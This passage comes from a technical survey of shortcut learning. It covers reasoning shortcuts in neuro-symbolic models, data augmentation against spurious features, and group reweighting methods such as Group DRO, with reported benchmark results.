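| Sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 |

The XOR of three bits is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. A shared reader that flips all three bits also flips the label, so the shortcut for two bits doesn't work for three.

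How ambiguous a rule is depends on the extractor. If the extractor can learn any map, more maps fit AND than XOR, because seven of the eight combinations have the label 0 under AND. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* counts only maps of a simple linear form and finds the opposite order, with 6 that fit AND and 24 that fit XOR. When the training data is cut to a single example, the number for XOR rises to 192.

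Marconato and colleagues tested how architecture affects shortcut learning by training DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on three-bit XOR and digit addition, with every combination in the data. They trained models until each method had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the extractor could mix its inputs, every XOR model learned a shortcut, as did 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks on digit addition. No model learned a shortcut when the extractor had to process each bit or digit separately.

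The experiment also shows that the count does not tell us how likely a model is to learn the intended map. If training picked one of the 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps at random, it would almost never find the intended one, yet about one in six Semantic Loss models did. Some maps are more likely to be learned than others, and a count above 1 means only that the labels do not rule out every wrong map.

Reading each digit separately isn't enough to learn correct concepts when the training data lack important combinations. In the same researchers' experiment with swapped even and odd digits, the training data held only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and none of them mixed even and odd. All three methods read the digits separately, but none had a concept F1 above 0.3 out of 100.

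### When low label error means low concept error

The counting theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Other researchers have studied how large the concept error can be when the label error is small but not zero. The overview by Marconato and colleagues collects their results.

Yang and colleagues (2024) define the *knowledge complexity* of a set of rules as the average number of concept vectors that a label excludes:

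KC = E_y [ number of concept vectors c that the rules exclude when the label is y ]

KC is the average number of concept vectors that a label excludes, taken over the labels in the data. In the driving example with two concepts, "go" excludes three of the four concept vectors and "stop" excludes one. If half of the images have each label, KC is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The maximum is the number of concept vectors minus one, here 3, and KC reaches it only if every label leaves exactly one concept vector.

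Yang and colleagues prove that whenever KC is below this maximum, some extractor has zero label risk and unbounded concept risk. Risk here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For example, the swapped extractor gives the true concepts a probability near 0 when there is only a pedestrian, and −log p grows without limit as p approaches 0.

One kind of confident mistake is enough to make the average infinite, even if the model gets most concepts right, so "unbounded" sounds worse than it is. The theorem also describes the worst case, an extractor that can learn any map. Digit addition is below the maximum because ten pairs of digits add up to 9, but a shared reader trained on all the pairs has only the intended solution.

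Wang and colleagues (2023) studied shared readers of this kind. They call a rule for k inputs *k-unambiguous* if k copies of one concept never give the same label as k copies of another. The addition of two digits qualifies, because c + c is different for every digit c. Two-bit XOR does not, because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. For a k-unambiguous rule, they prove that as the label error approaches zero,

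concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/k)

To see where the exponent comes from, suppose the reader mistakes a share p of all 4s for 7s. When both images show a 4, it makes the mistake twice with probability p², and the sum comes out as 14 instead of 8. The label error therefore can't be much smaller than p², so p can't be much larger than the square root of the label error. A label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant factor. The guarantee also requires a lot of data, because the number of training examples needed for a concept error of ε grows at least as fast as 1/ε^k.

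If a rule is not k-unambiguous, a model can get every label right and every concept wrong. In two-bit XOR, for example, reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 leaves the labels unchanged. Even a k-unambiguous rule does not guarantee correct concepts on every dataset. Addition is k-unambiguous, but if the data contain only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, 60 ways of assigning values to the four digits still fit. The argument with the two 4s works only if the data include pairs of equal digits.

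He and Li (2025) take the data into account by treating the training set as a *constraint satisfaction problem*. The unknowns are the readings of the digits, and each training sum constrains them. According to the overview, they prove that the concepts are learnable exactly when this problem has one solution. If it has several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions differ. Adding the training sum 5 + 5 to the example above, for instance, leaves six solutions, which give the same readings for 4 and 5 but not for 2 and 3.

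Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a similar formulation and look for a simpler test. They require that swapping two concept values in one solution never produces another solution. Any task without shortcuts passes this test, but so do some tasks with shortcuts. For example, a task might assign the values 0, 1 and 2 to three symbols A, B and C under two rules: B is one more than A, and C is one more than B, with 0 following 2. The values (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules. Getting from one solution to another changes all three values, which a single swap cannot do, so the task passes the test despite having shortcuts.

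Their analysis deals mainly with one-to-one maps, in which no two digits are read as the same digit, so it can miss shortcuts that merge concepts. In one of their examples, the digits are 0 to 4 and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The intended map is the only one-to-one map that fits all four sums. But a map that sends both 2 and 4 to 3, and 3 to 2, also fits them, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Takemura and colleagues can search for both kinds of map, and searching for both is safer for neural networks, because they often merge concepts.

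### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that an image determines its concepts is reasonable for clean handwritten digits, but less so for a dashcam image where a parked van hides half a pedestrian. The sources differ on real driving data. The overview lists BDD-OIA among the datasets that satisfy both main assumptions, while the benchmark suite leaves it out of the tasks its counting method applies to.

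If the rules allow several labels for the same concepts, such as "go" and "turn left" at a green light, reducing the count to 1 no longer guarantees correct concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that there can then be solutions that are not mixtures of the counted maps, and that these may even be the only solutions.

The theory also requires the list of concepts to be complete. Suppose drivers in the training data stop for fallen trees, but the model has no concept for trees and its only rule is to stop for pedestrians and red lights. It can fit those images only by predicting a pedestrian or a red light that isn't there. The incomplete rules force the model to get concepts wrong, which the correct rules in the earlier examples only allowed.

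Finally, most of the theory assumes that the extractor can learn any map. No real network is that flexible, and some of the counted maps may be very hard to learn. A huge count may therefore overstate the danger, though a count of 1 is still reassuring for any extractor that can represent the intended map.

### When the model learns the rules too

In all these results the rules are fixed, but many models learn them along with the concepts. A *concept-bottleneck model*, for example, predicts a set of concepts and then computes the label from them with a simple learned layer, often a weighted sum. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such models.

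A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a combination of concepts and learned rules that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the intended combination by more than a renaming of the concepts. Renaming doesn't count because concepts learned without concept labels have no names. A model that uses "7" for 3 and "3" for 7 is as good as the intended one if its rules account for the swap. In a joint reasoning shortcut, the concepts, the rules or both can be wrong.

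Bortolotti and colleagues' main example is a model that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain the ordered pairs (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even), but not (even, odd). A model can succeed on these data by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the training pairs, which is correct, but −1 for (even, odd), which is wrong. When they trained a concept-bottleneck model on these data without concept labels, its label F1 was 0.99 on the familiar combinations and 0.01 on the missing one.

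Joint shortcuts are counted by summing over pairs of a map and a rule instead of over maps alone, and subtracting the pairs that differ from the intended one only by renaming. For the parity task with the digits 0 to 3, all combinations in the data and separate reading, there are 63 shortcuts if the rule is fixed. The reader must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it for every digit. In both cases, each of the four digits can be read in two ways, which gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 maps. The readings of the two digits being added can also be swapped, because their order doesn't affect the sum. This doubles the number to 64, which is the intended map plus the 63 shortcuts.

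If the model learns the rule too, the number rises to about 111,000. (The main text of the paper gives 64 and about 100,000 for the digits 0 to 4, but direct counting shows that these figures belong to the digits 0 to 3. With 0 to 4, there are about 360 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 116 million with a learned one.)

The jump from 63 to 111,000 exaggerates the difference. A model that reduces four digits to two concepts never uses most of its table of rules, yet each way of filling in the unused entries is counted as a separate shortcut. Without these duplicates, Bortolotti and colleagues estimate 127 joint shortcuts, about twice the number with a fixed rule. The gap widens with more digits. For eight digits, they estimate about 262,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million joint ones, again without duplicates.

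Their experiments compare fixed and learned rules. All the models read the digits separately and had no concept labels. Before scoring the learned concepts, the researchers matched them to the true digits as favourably as possible. Ordinary digit addition has no shortcuts under these conditions. On that task, the concept-bottleneck model reached a concept F1 of 0.99 and learned the addition rule perfectly, so learning the rules is not a problem in itself.

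On the parity task, with all ten digits and all combinations in the data, the results were much worse. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, scored 0.99 on the labels but 0.43 on the concepts. A variant with probabilistic logic that learned its own rule also scored 0.99 on the labels but 0.07 on the concepts. Having the correct rule helped, but the concepts were still wrong more often than not. The variant's concept collapse was 0.80, meaning it used two of its ten digit concepts, as many as the parity shortcut needs. This fits the simplicity bias of ordinary networks, since two concepts and a small table are simpler than ten concepts and a large one.

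Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if no joint shortcuts remain in the count, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming. Besides the two main assumptions, the proof requires that splitting probability between concept vectors with different labels never makes a label more probable than putting it all on one of them would.

### Do rules lead to better concepts than a plain network learns?

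In 2024 the benchmark suite compared models that work through concepts with two ordinary networks on the same tasks. One network was trained directly from input to label, and the other first processed the input with CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. The three concept-based models were a concept-bottleneck model, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.

Plain networks have no explicit concepts, so the researchers used TCAV to extract concepts afterwards. This method uses examples of a concept to look for a matching direction in a network's internal activity. The concept-bottleneck model received some concept labels, because without them it would have been equivalent to a plain network. The neural-symbolic models received the rules but no concept labels.

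The digit task used the restricted even and odd pairs described above. In Kand-Logic, the model sees several images of coloured shapes and decides whether they follow the same pattern, such as whether each contains shapes of three different colours. SDD-OIA consists of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same concepts and actions as BDD-OIA. Each cell gives label F1 followed by concept F1, and the last column gives label F1 on traffic scenes with changed rules.

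| Model | Digit sums | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | SDD-OIA, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept-bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network with CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

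Rules helped predict the labels in the digit-sum task, where DeepProbLog scored 0.94 and the plain network 0.57, although the plain network's scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.38). On the other two tasks, networks without rules had the best label scores.

The rules improved the learned concepts little or not at all. On digit sums, the neural-symbolic models did no better than the plain network, and on the traffic scenes they were ahead by 0.05 at most. The comparison is rough, because TCAV adds noise and may miss concepts that a network represents. Even so, a concept F1 of 0.06 is poor for a model with a label F1 of 0.94.

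DeepProbLog also merged concepts heavily, with a collapse of 0.61 on digit sums, 0.69 on Kand-Logic and 0.86 on the traffic scenes. The plain network's collapse was lower, at 0.29, 0.17 and 0.43, but noise from TCAV probably makes its figures look better than they should. Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse on Kand-Logic but a concept F1 of only 0.35, so keeping concepts separate did not make them correct.

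The concept-bottleneck model had the best concepts on all three tasks, probably because of its concept labels. It had these labels for only 100 examples in digit sums (covering just the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9), 20 in Kand-Logic and about 700 in the traffic scenes. Its scores for predicting the final label on Kand-Logic and the traffic scenes were the lowest of the five models, which the researchers attribute to a final layer too simple for the rules of those tasks.

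In the last column, the rules are changed to let an ambulance pass a red light in an emergency. DeepProbLog lost 0.18 and Logic Tensor Networks lost 0.10, while the plain network lost 0.46. Part of the difference may be because an engineer can give a neural-symbolic model the new rules, whereas a plain network has no rules to replace. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network with CLIP has no rules to replace either and lost only 0.09.

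## Does changing the training examples remove shortcuts?

If nearly every training photograph of a cow shows grass, one remedy is to make pictures of cows on beaches, in streets and in barns. *Data augmentation* adds altered copies of training examples. When it targets a shortcut, the copies vary the spurious feature but keep the label, so the feature stops predicting the label.

The two-feature example shows how this can work even in a model that memorises exceptions. Suppose each of the 100 examples appears twice with the same private input, once with s = +1 and once with s = −1. Any weight on s raises the margin of one copy and lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the maximum-margin solution sets that weight to zero. The model still memorises a little, but its score for a new example is 0.5c, which always has the right sign. Without the copies, the score was about 0.21c + 0.64s,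 regardless of how the examples were weighted.

For this to work, somebody has to know which feature to vary, and the edit has to leave the core feature alone.

### Repainting photographs

In an early large-scale test, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time, while people chose it 96% of the time.

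The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but replaced the texture. To check that texture no longer identified the class, they trained a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, and it coped better with almost every kind of image distortion, though not with blurring.

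Training on the repainted images alone reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, partly because the repainted images look so different and partly because texture is useful evidence in photographs. Training on both sets and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone brought accuracy back to 76.7%.

### Rewriting texts

A second kind of edit changes the core feature and the label together and leaves everything else as it was. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The word "horror" was more common in the original negative reviews, but people usually kept it when rewriting, so it appears in about as many positive reviews as negative ones when the original and rewritten reviews are combined.

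They compared training sets of equal size, one with 3,400 original reviews and one with 1,700 originals and their rewritten versions:

| Model | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites | Accuracy on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Bi-LSTM | Originals and rewrites | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
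| BERT | Originals and rewrites | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The Bi-LSTM is an older kind of network trained from scratch, while BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The Amazon column is the better evidence because the rewritten test reviews came from the same exercise as the training ones. BERT distinguished rewrites from originals 77.3% of the time, so a model may partly learn the rewriters' style.

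Later results were mixed, and Joshi and He (2021) give a reason in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. If the second sentence is "two children are eating" and it follows from the first, a rewriter can break the link by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, as a spurious feature would, so the model learns to ignore it. The model will then fail when "three children" replaces "two children", because the number also affects whether the second sentence follows.

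In a linear model whose core and spurious features are equally informative, editing only some of the core features can provably be worse than no augmentation. This happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal, measured by the squared length of its mean.

Joshi and He found the same problem with RoBERTa, another pretrained language model. Training on rewrites that only inserted words raised accuracy on new examples of that kind from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on examples that changed a negation. On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, training on rewrites that replaced single words improved accuracy on every kind of edit they tested. They also found that the human rewrites for inference strengthened existing biases towards overlapping words and negation, so editing can introduce spurious patterns.

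Language models now make such rewriting easy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a system that finds the word pairs most strongly associated with one label, then has a language model edit the first sentence until a different label applies. Several other models check the result. The instructions allow changes only to the subject, action or setting, so quantifiers and negation may remain unedited, and Joshi and He warn about this gap. *CoBA* (2025) rewrites texts to counter several biases at once and notes that data generated for one model may not help another.

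Automatic editing also has a theoretical limit. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that augmentation may not make a model's predictions invariant to a spurious feature if the edits rely on a guess about each input's most likely context.

### Mixing examples

Mixing methods don't require anyone to name the spurious feature. The original method, *mixup*, blends random pairs of examples and their labels. InterpoLated Learning, by Korakakis and colleagues, is more selective. It takes an ordinary example xᵢ and an exception xⱼ with the same label, and blends the network's internal representations of them:

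zᵢ = (1 − λ) · f(xᵢ) + λ · f(xⱼ)

Here f(x) is the representation of x, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The blend keeps the shared label, and the exceptions themselves stay unblended.

Blending the inputs directly in the two-feature example would leave c unchanged, because c equals y in both blended examples. The spurious feature is y in one and −y in the other, so its blended value is (1 − 2λ)y, which averages half its original size but still agrees with the label.

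Korakakis and colleagues tested the method on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, and on HANS, a test set in which overlapping words are a misleading clue. They also used CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments:

| Method | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | CivilComments minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Mixup | 84.7% | 69.3% | 66.9% |
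| LISA | 84.5% | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 73.9% |

LISA blends examples across groups and needs group labels, while InterpoLated Learning works without them. On MNLI, InterpoLated Learning's small auxiliary model identified about 95% of the exceptions. The direction of the blend affects which examples the model gets right. Mixing ordinary examples into the exceptions improved accuracy on ordinary examples but reduced it on exceptions.

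The network still carries information about the shortcut. A probe could recover word overlap from the representation almost as easily as after standard training, with scores of 2.7 and 2.9 respectively and a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. The method also works by blending in examples where the shortcut fails, so it can't be applied when the training data contains no such examples.

### Edits made by generative models

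Image generators can create the missing training images that don't follow the shortcut. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) starts with images that a standard network classifies with low loss, since these usually follow the shortcut. A segmentation model marks the part that defines the class, such as the animal or the hair, and the image generator Stable Diffusion replaces it with its counterpart from the other class. On Waterbirds, for example, a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest.

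A filter then keeps an edited image only if the standard network has become less confident in the old label and the edited region supports the new one. It removed 924 of 2,412 generated images on Waterbirds and 433 of 800 on MetaShift, where cats tend to appear with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes. Many of the failed edits came from photographs in which the dog was tiny or missing.

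Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 42.2% to 85.8% on celebrity hair colour and from 67.0% to 81.2% on MetaShift. On hair colour, average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. A simpler method, retraining only a network's last layer on real, balanced data, nearly matched that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (92.9%) and did better on hair colour (88.3%), but did worse on MetaShift (72.8%). Yazdan Parast and colleagues also used group labels to choose their settings, so their method still needs some knowledge of the shortcut.

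Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tried to do without group labels. The method compares a network's mistakes with its confident successes, has other models describe the differences, and turns these into candidate edits. It tests whether each edit changes the network's score, then retrains on the edits that do. Alavi compared generated edits with exact ones, which are possible when researchers have assembled the images from separate parts. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

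| Dataset | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 44.8% | 42.8% | – |
| Spawrious, easier version | 55.1% | 73.2% | – |
| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1% | 46.5% | – |

UrbanCars shows cars with two misleading clues, and Spawrious shows dog breeds that tend to appear in particular places. The generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits switched the background to the other type. On hair colour, where the spurious feature is hard to separate from the core one, the method discarded the useful gender edit or found no edit worth keeping. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast generators change hair colour and gender together.

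An edit that alters the core feature but keeps the old label does more harm than one that changes nothing. Alavi calculates how many such errors a linear model can tolerate. Let p be the share of examples in which the core feature is right, and q the share in which the unedited shortcuts are right when they all agree. If a fraction δ of the edits reverse the core feature, it remains right in p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ of the examples. This must exceed q, which gives

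δ < (p − q)/(2p − 1)

If the core feature is perfect and one unedited shortcut is right 90% of the time, the limit is 10%. If every shortcut has been edited, q is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. Unequal class sizes make both limits stricter.

Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. When the edits varied only the background, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits pasted in the wrong kind of bird. The predicted limit on such edits, adjusted for class sizes, was 3%.

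### When removing one shortcut makes another worse

Real photographs usually contain several spurious features, and reducing a model's reliance on one can make it rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

UrbanCars is an image dataset built to study models trained on data with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each background is urban or country, and so is each object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the car in 95% of training images. The object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

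Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect images in which both clues mislead, so the researchers measured three separate drops from in-distribution accuracy:

| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F augmentation | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
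| Balancing by object only | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

A negative drop means that accuracy rose. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes patches of one image into another, roughly halved the drop for misleading objects but tripled it for misleading backgrounds. Discarding examples until the object no longer predicted the label had an even larger side effect. CF+F, which edits the misleading clues themselves, had a smaller one. It increased the background drop by only 0.7 points and greatly improved accuracy when both clues were misleading.

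Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. They then retrained the last layer of such a network with different augmentations. Repainting the textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Varying the backgrounds had the same side effect. This evidence is weak because ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so a difference of six points amounts to three images.

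The proposed fix, Last Layer Ensemble, uses a separate augmentation for each known shortcut. The augmentations share one network, but each trains its own final layer. Another classifier learns to recognise which augmentation an image has undergone. At test time, this classifier weights the final layers by how closely the new image resembles each kind of augmented image. On ImageNet, the method reduced the watermark's effect on cartons to 10 points and also lowered reliance on texture and background. The watermark effect was 18 points with a single final layer trained on all the augmentations, and 36 with separate layers whose outputs were simply averaged. The method requires designers to know every shortcut they want to remove.

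In 2026, Alavi explained when the problem occurs in a linear model. Each feature has a strength s = ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the fraction of training examples in which it agrees with the label. The model answers correctly when the features that point to the right label have a greater total strength than those that point to the wrong one.

Suppose a car's body is a 90% reliable clue, with strength 2.2, while the background and the object are each 95% reliable, with strength 2.9. The totals for images with a misleading background are these:

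| Features varied by augmentation | Object matches | Object also misleads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.6 |
| Object | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |
| Object and background | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Varying the object turns a correct answer into a wrong one when the object matches, because the object had been cancelling out the background. The model relies on the background as much as before, so a larger drop in accuracy does not prove that this reliance has grown. The worst case still improves, from −3.6 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, and that covering them all is unnecessary once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

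The Waterbirds photographs with watermarks followed this pattern. Varying the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Varying the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with no edits to 93.4% with varied backgrounds, 85.8% with varied watermarks and 98.2% with both.

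When there are many shortcuts, varying only some of them in the training examples can lower accuracy. In a cat-and-dog task with eight artificial shortcuts, varying four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

A remedy for one shortcut can also reduce others when they share the same signal. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. Training with blurring, greyscale conversion and random colour changes made a network much less sensitive to several kinds of trace. A separate correction after training, aimed only at traces of JPEG compression, also reduced sensitivity to others, such as those of resizing. Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts earlier work on the Whac-A-Mole problem. The two findings are probably compatible, because these traces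 are all fine pixel patterns, whereas the shortcuts in the earlier work, such as a cow beside a car and the road behind it, have little in common.

### Can augmentation fix the concepts in a neural-symbolic model?

Augmentation can help a neural-symbolic model whose extractor relies on the wrong part of the image. If the extractor uses zebra crossings to detect pedestrians, adding pictures of pedestrians on country roads to the training data will make that shortcut less useful.

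Changing how the training images look does not help when the rules allow the wrong meaning. New weather, colours or backgrounds change a pedestrian's appearance, but the label is still "stop" for both a pedestrian and a red light. The total in the counting theorem therefore stays the same, and all 27 maps in the driving example still fit the labels. An extractor that swaps the two concepts may learn to swap them in every kind of weather. Altered copies can also be used for contrastive learning on concepts, which discourages an extractor from merging different concepts but still allows it to swap them consistently.

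A careless edit to the training examples can make the concepts a model learns worse. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. If 6 + 1 = 7 keeps its label after the rotation, the digit reader has to get 7 from a picture of a 9 and a 1. It can fit both versions only by reading 6 and 9 as the same digit. If the data also contain 9 + 1 = 10, it cannot fit all the examples.

An editor can deliberately change a concept in an example and update the label to match. Replacing the 4 in 4 + 5 = 9 with another 5 gives 5 + 5 = 10, one of the new combinations that rule out wrong readings. But to work out the new sum, the editor needs to know that the old digit was a 4 or that the other digit is a 5, which is already a form of concept supervision.

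## Does giving rare cases more weight help?

Reweighting leaves the training examples unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts toward the loss. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land. If every image had the same loss, the first group would contribute 62 times as much to the average as the second. Dividing each image's loss by the size of its group gives all four combinations of bird type and background equal weight.

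Weighting all groups equally does not always help. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal weighting lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a sentence-pair dataset, from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because the network fitted the smallest group at the expense of the others. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), sets the weights during training and reached 77.7%.

### Training for the worst group

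Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. An earlier algorithm simply picked the worst group at each step, which made training unstable. Group DRO instead gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them gradually:

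q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · loss_h)

The step size η controls how fast the weights move. After each adjustment, the network takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.1 and 1.5, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The weights become proportional to 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.55 and 0.5 × e^1.5 = 2.24, which gives 0.20 and 0.80 after rescaling. If the losses did not change, another step would give 0.06 and 0.94. In practice the extra weight reduces the larger loss, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

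When the loss is convex, fixed weights chosen in advance could replace the procedure, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that label noise is a problem for this objective. If 20% of one group's labels are wrong at random, a network that doesn't memorise the errors can't get its average loss on that group below about 0.5. Group DRO keeps moving weight towards the group anyway, which encourages the network to memorise the errors.

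Group DRO also stops helping when a large network fits all the training data. Once the loss is near zero on every group, giving the worst group more weight changes little. On CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour in photos of celebrities, Group DRO with ordinary settings reached 100% training accuracy on every group, but its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with standard training.

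Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a penalty on squared weights, 1,000 times the usual strength for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. The penalty alone doesn't explain the gain, because with standard training it gave only 37.8% and 21.3%. Standard training minimizes average loss, and when a network can't fit every example, that loss is lowest if the errors fall on the rare ones.

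Small groups still generalised worse than large ones, so the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the losses, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Discarding examples instead

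A cruder way to balance the groups is to cut them all down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each of the four groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with more elaborate methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. Discarding images gave 89.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 85.6% on that of CelebA, against 87.1% and 86.9% for Group DRO. Each pass through the data also took about an eighth of the time.

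Reweighting groups and discarding examples both balance the groups, but reweighting depends much more on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, the average over four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for discarding. This agrees with the earlier argument about private inputs, that removing examples can change the maximum-margin solution but reweighting them doesn't.

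The two methods become more alike when training stops early. The best reweighted model on CelebA was trained for only about three passes, which used just 44% of the majority examples and in effect discarded the rest.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance group sizes can lower the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group is more likely to contain extreme examples, which can shift the classifier's boundary.

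Discarding data did worse on MultiNLI, where it reached 68.9%, well below the 78.0% for Group DRO. The spurious feature there is negation words, which occur in only about 7% of the training pairs, so full balancing discards most of the data to remove a fairly mild shortcut.

### Finding the rare cases without group labels

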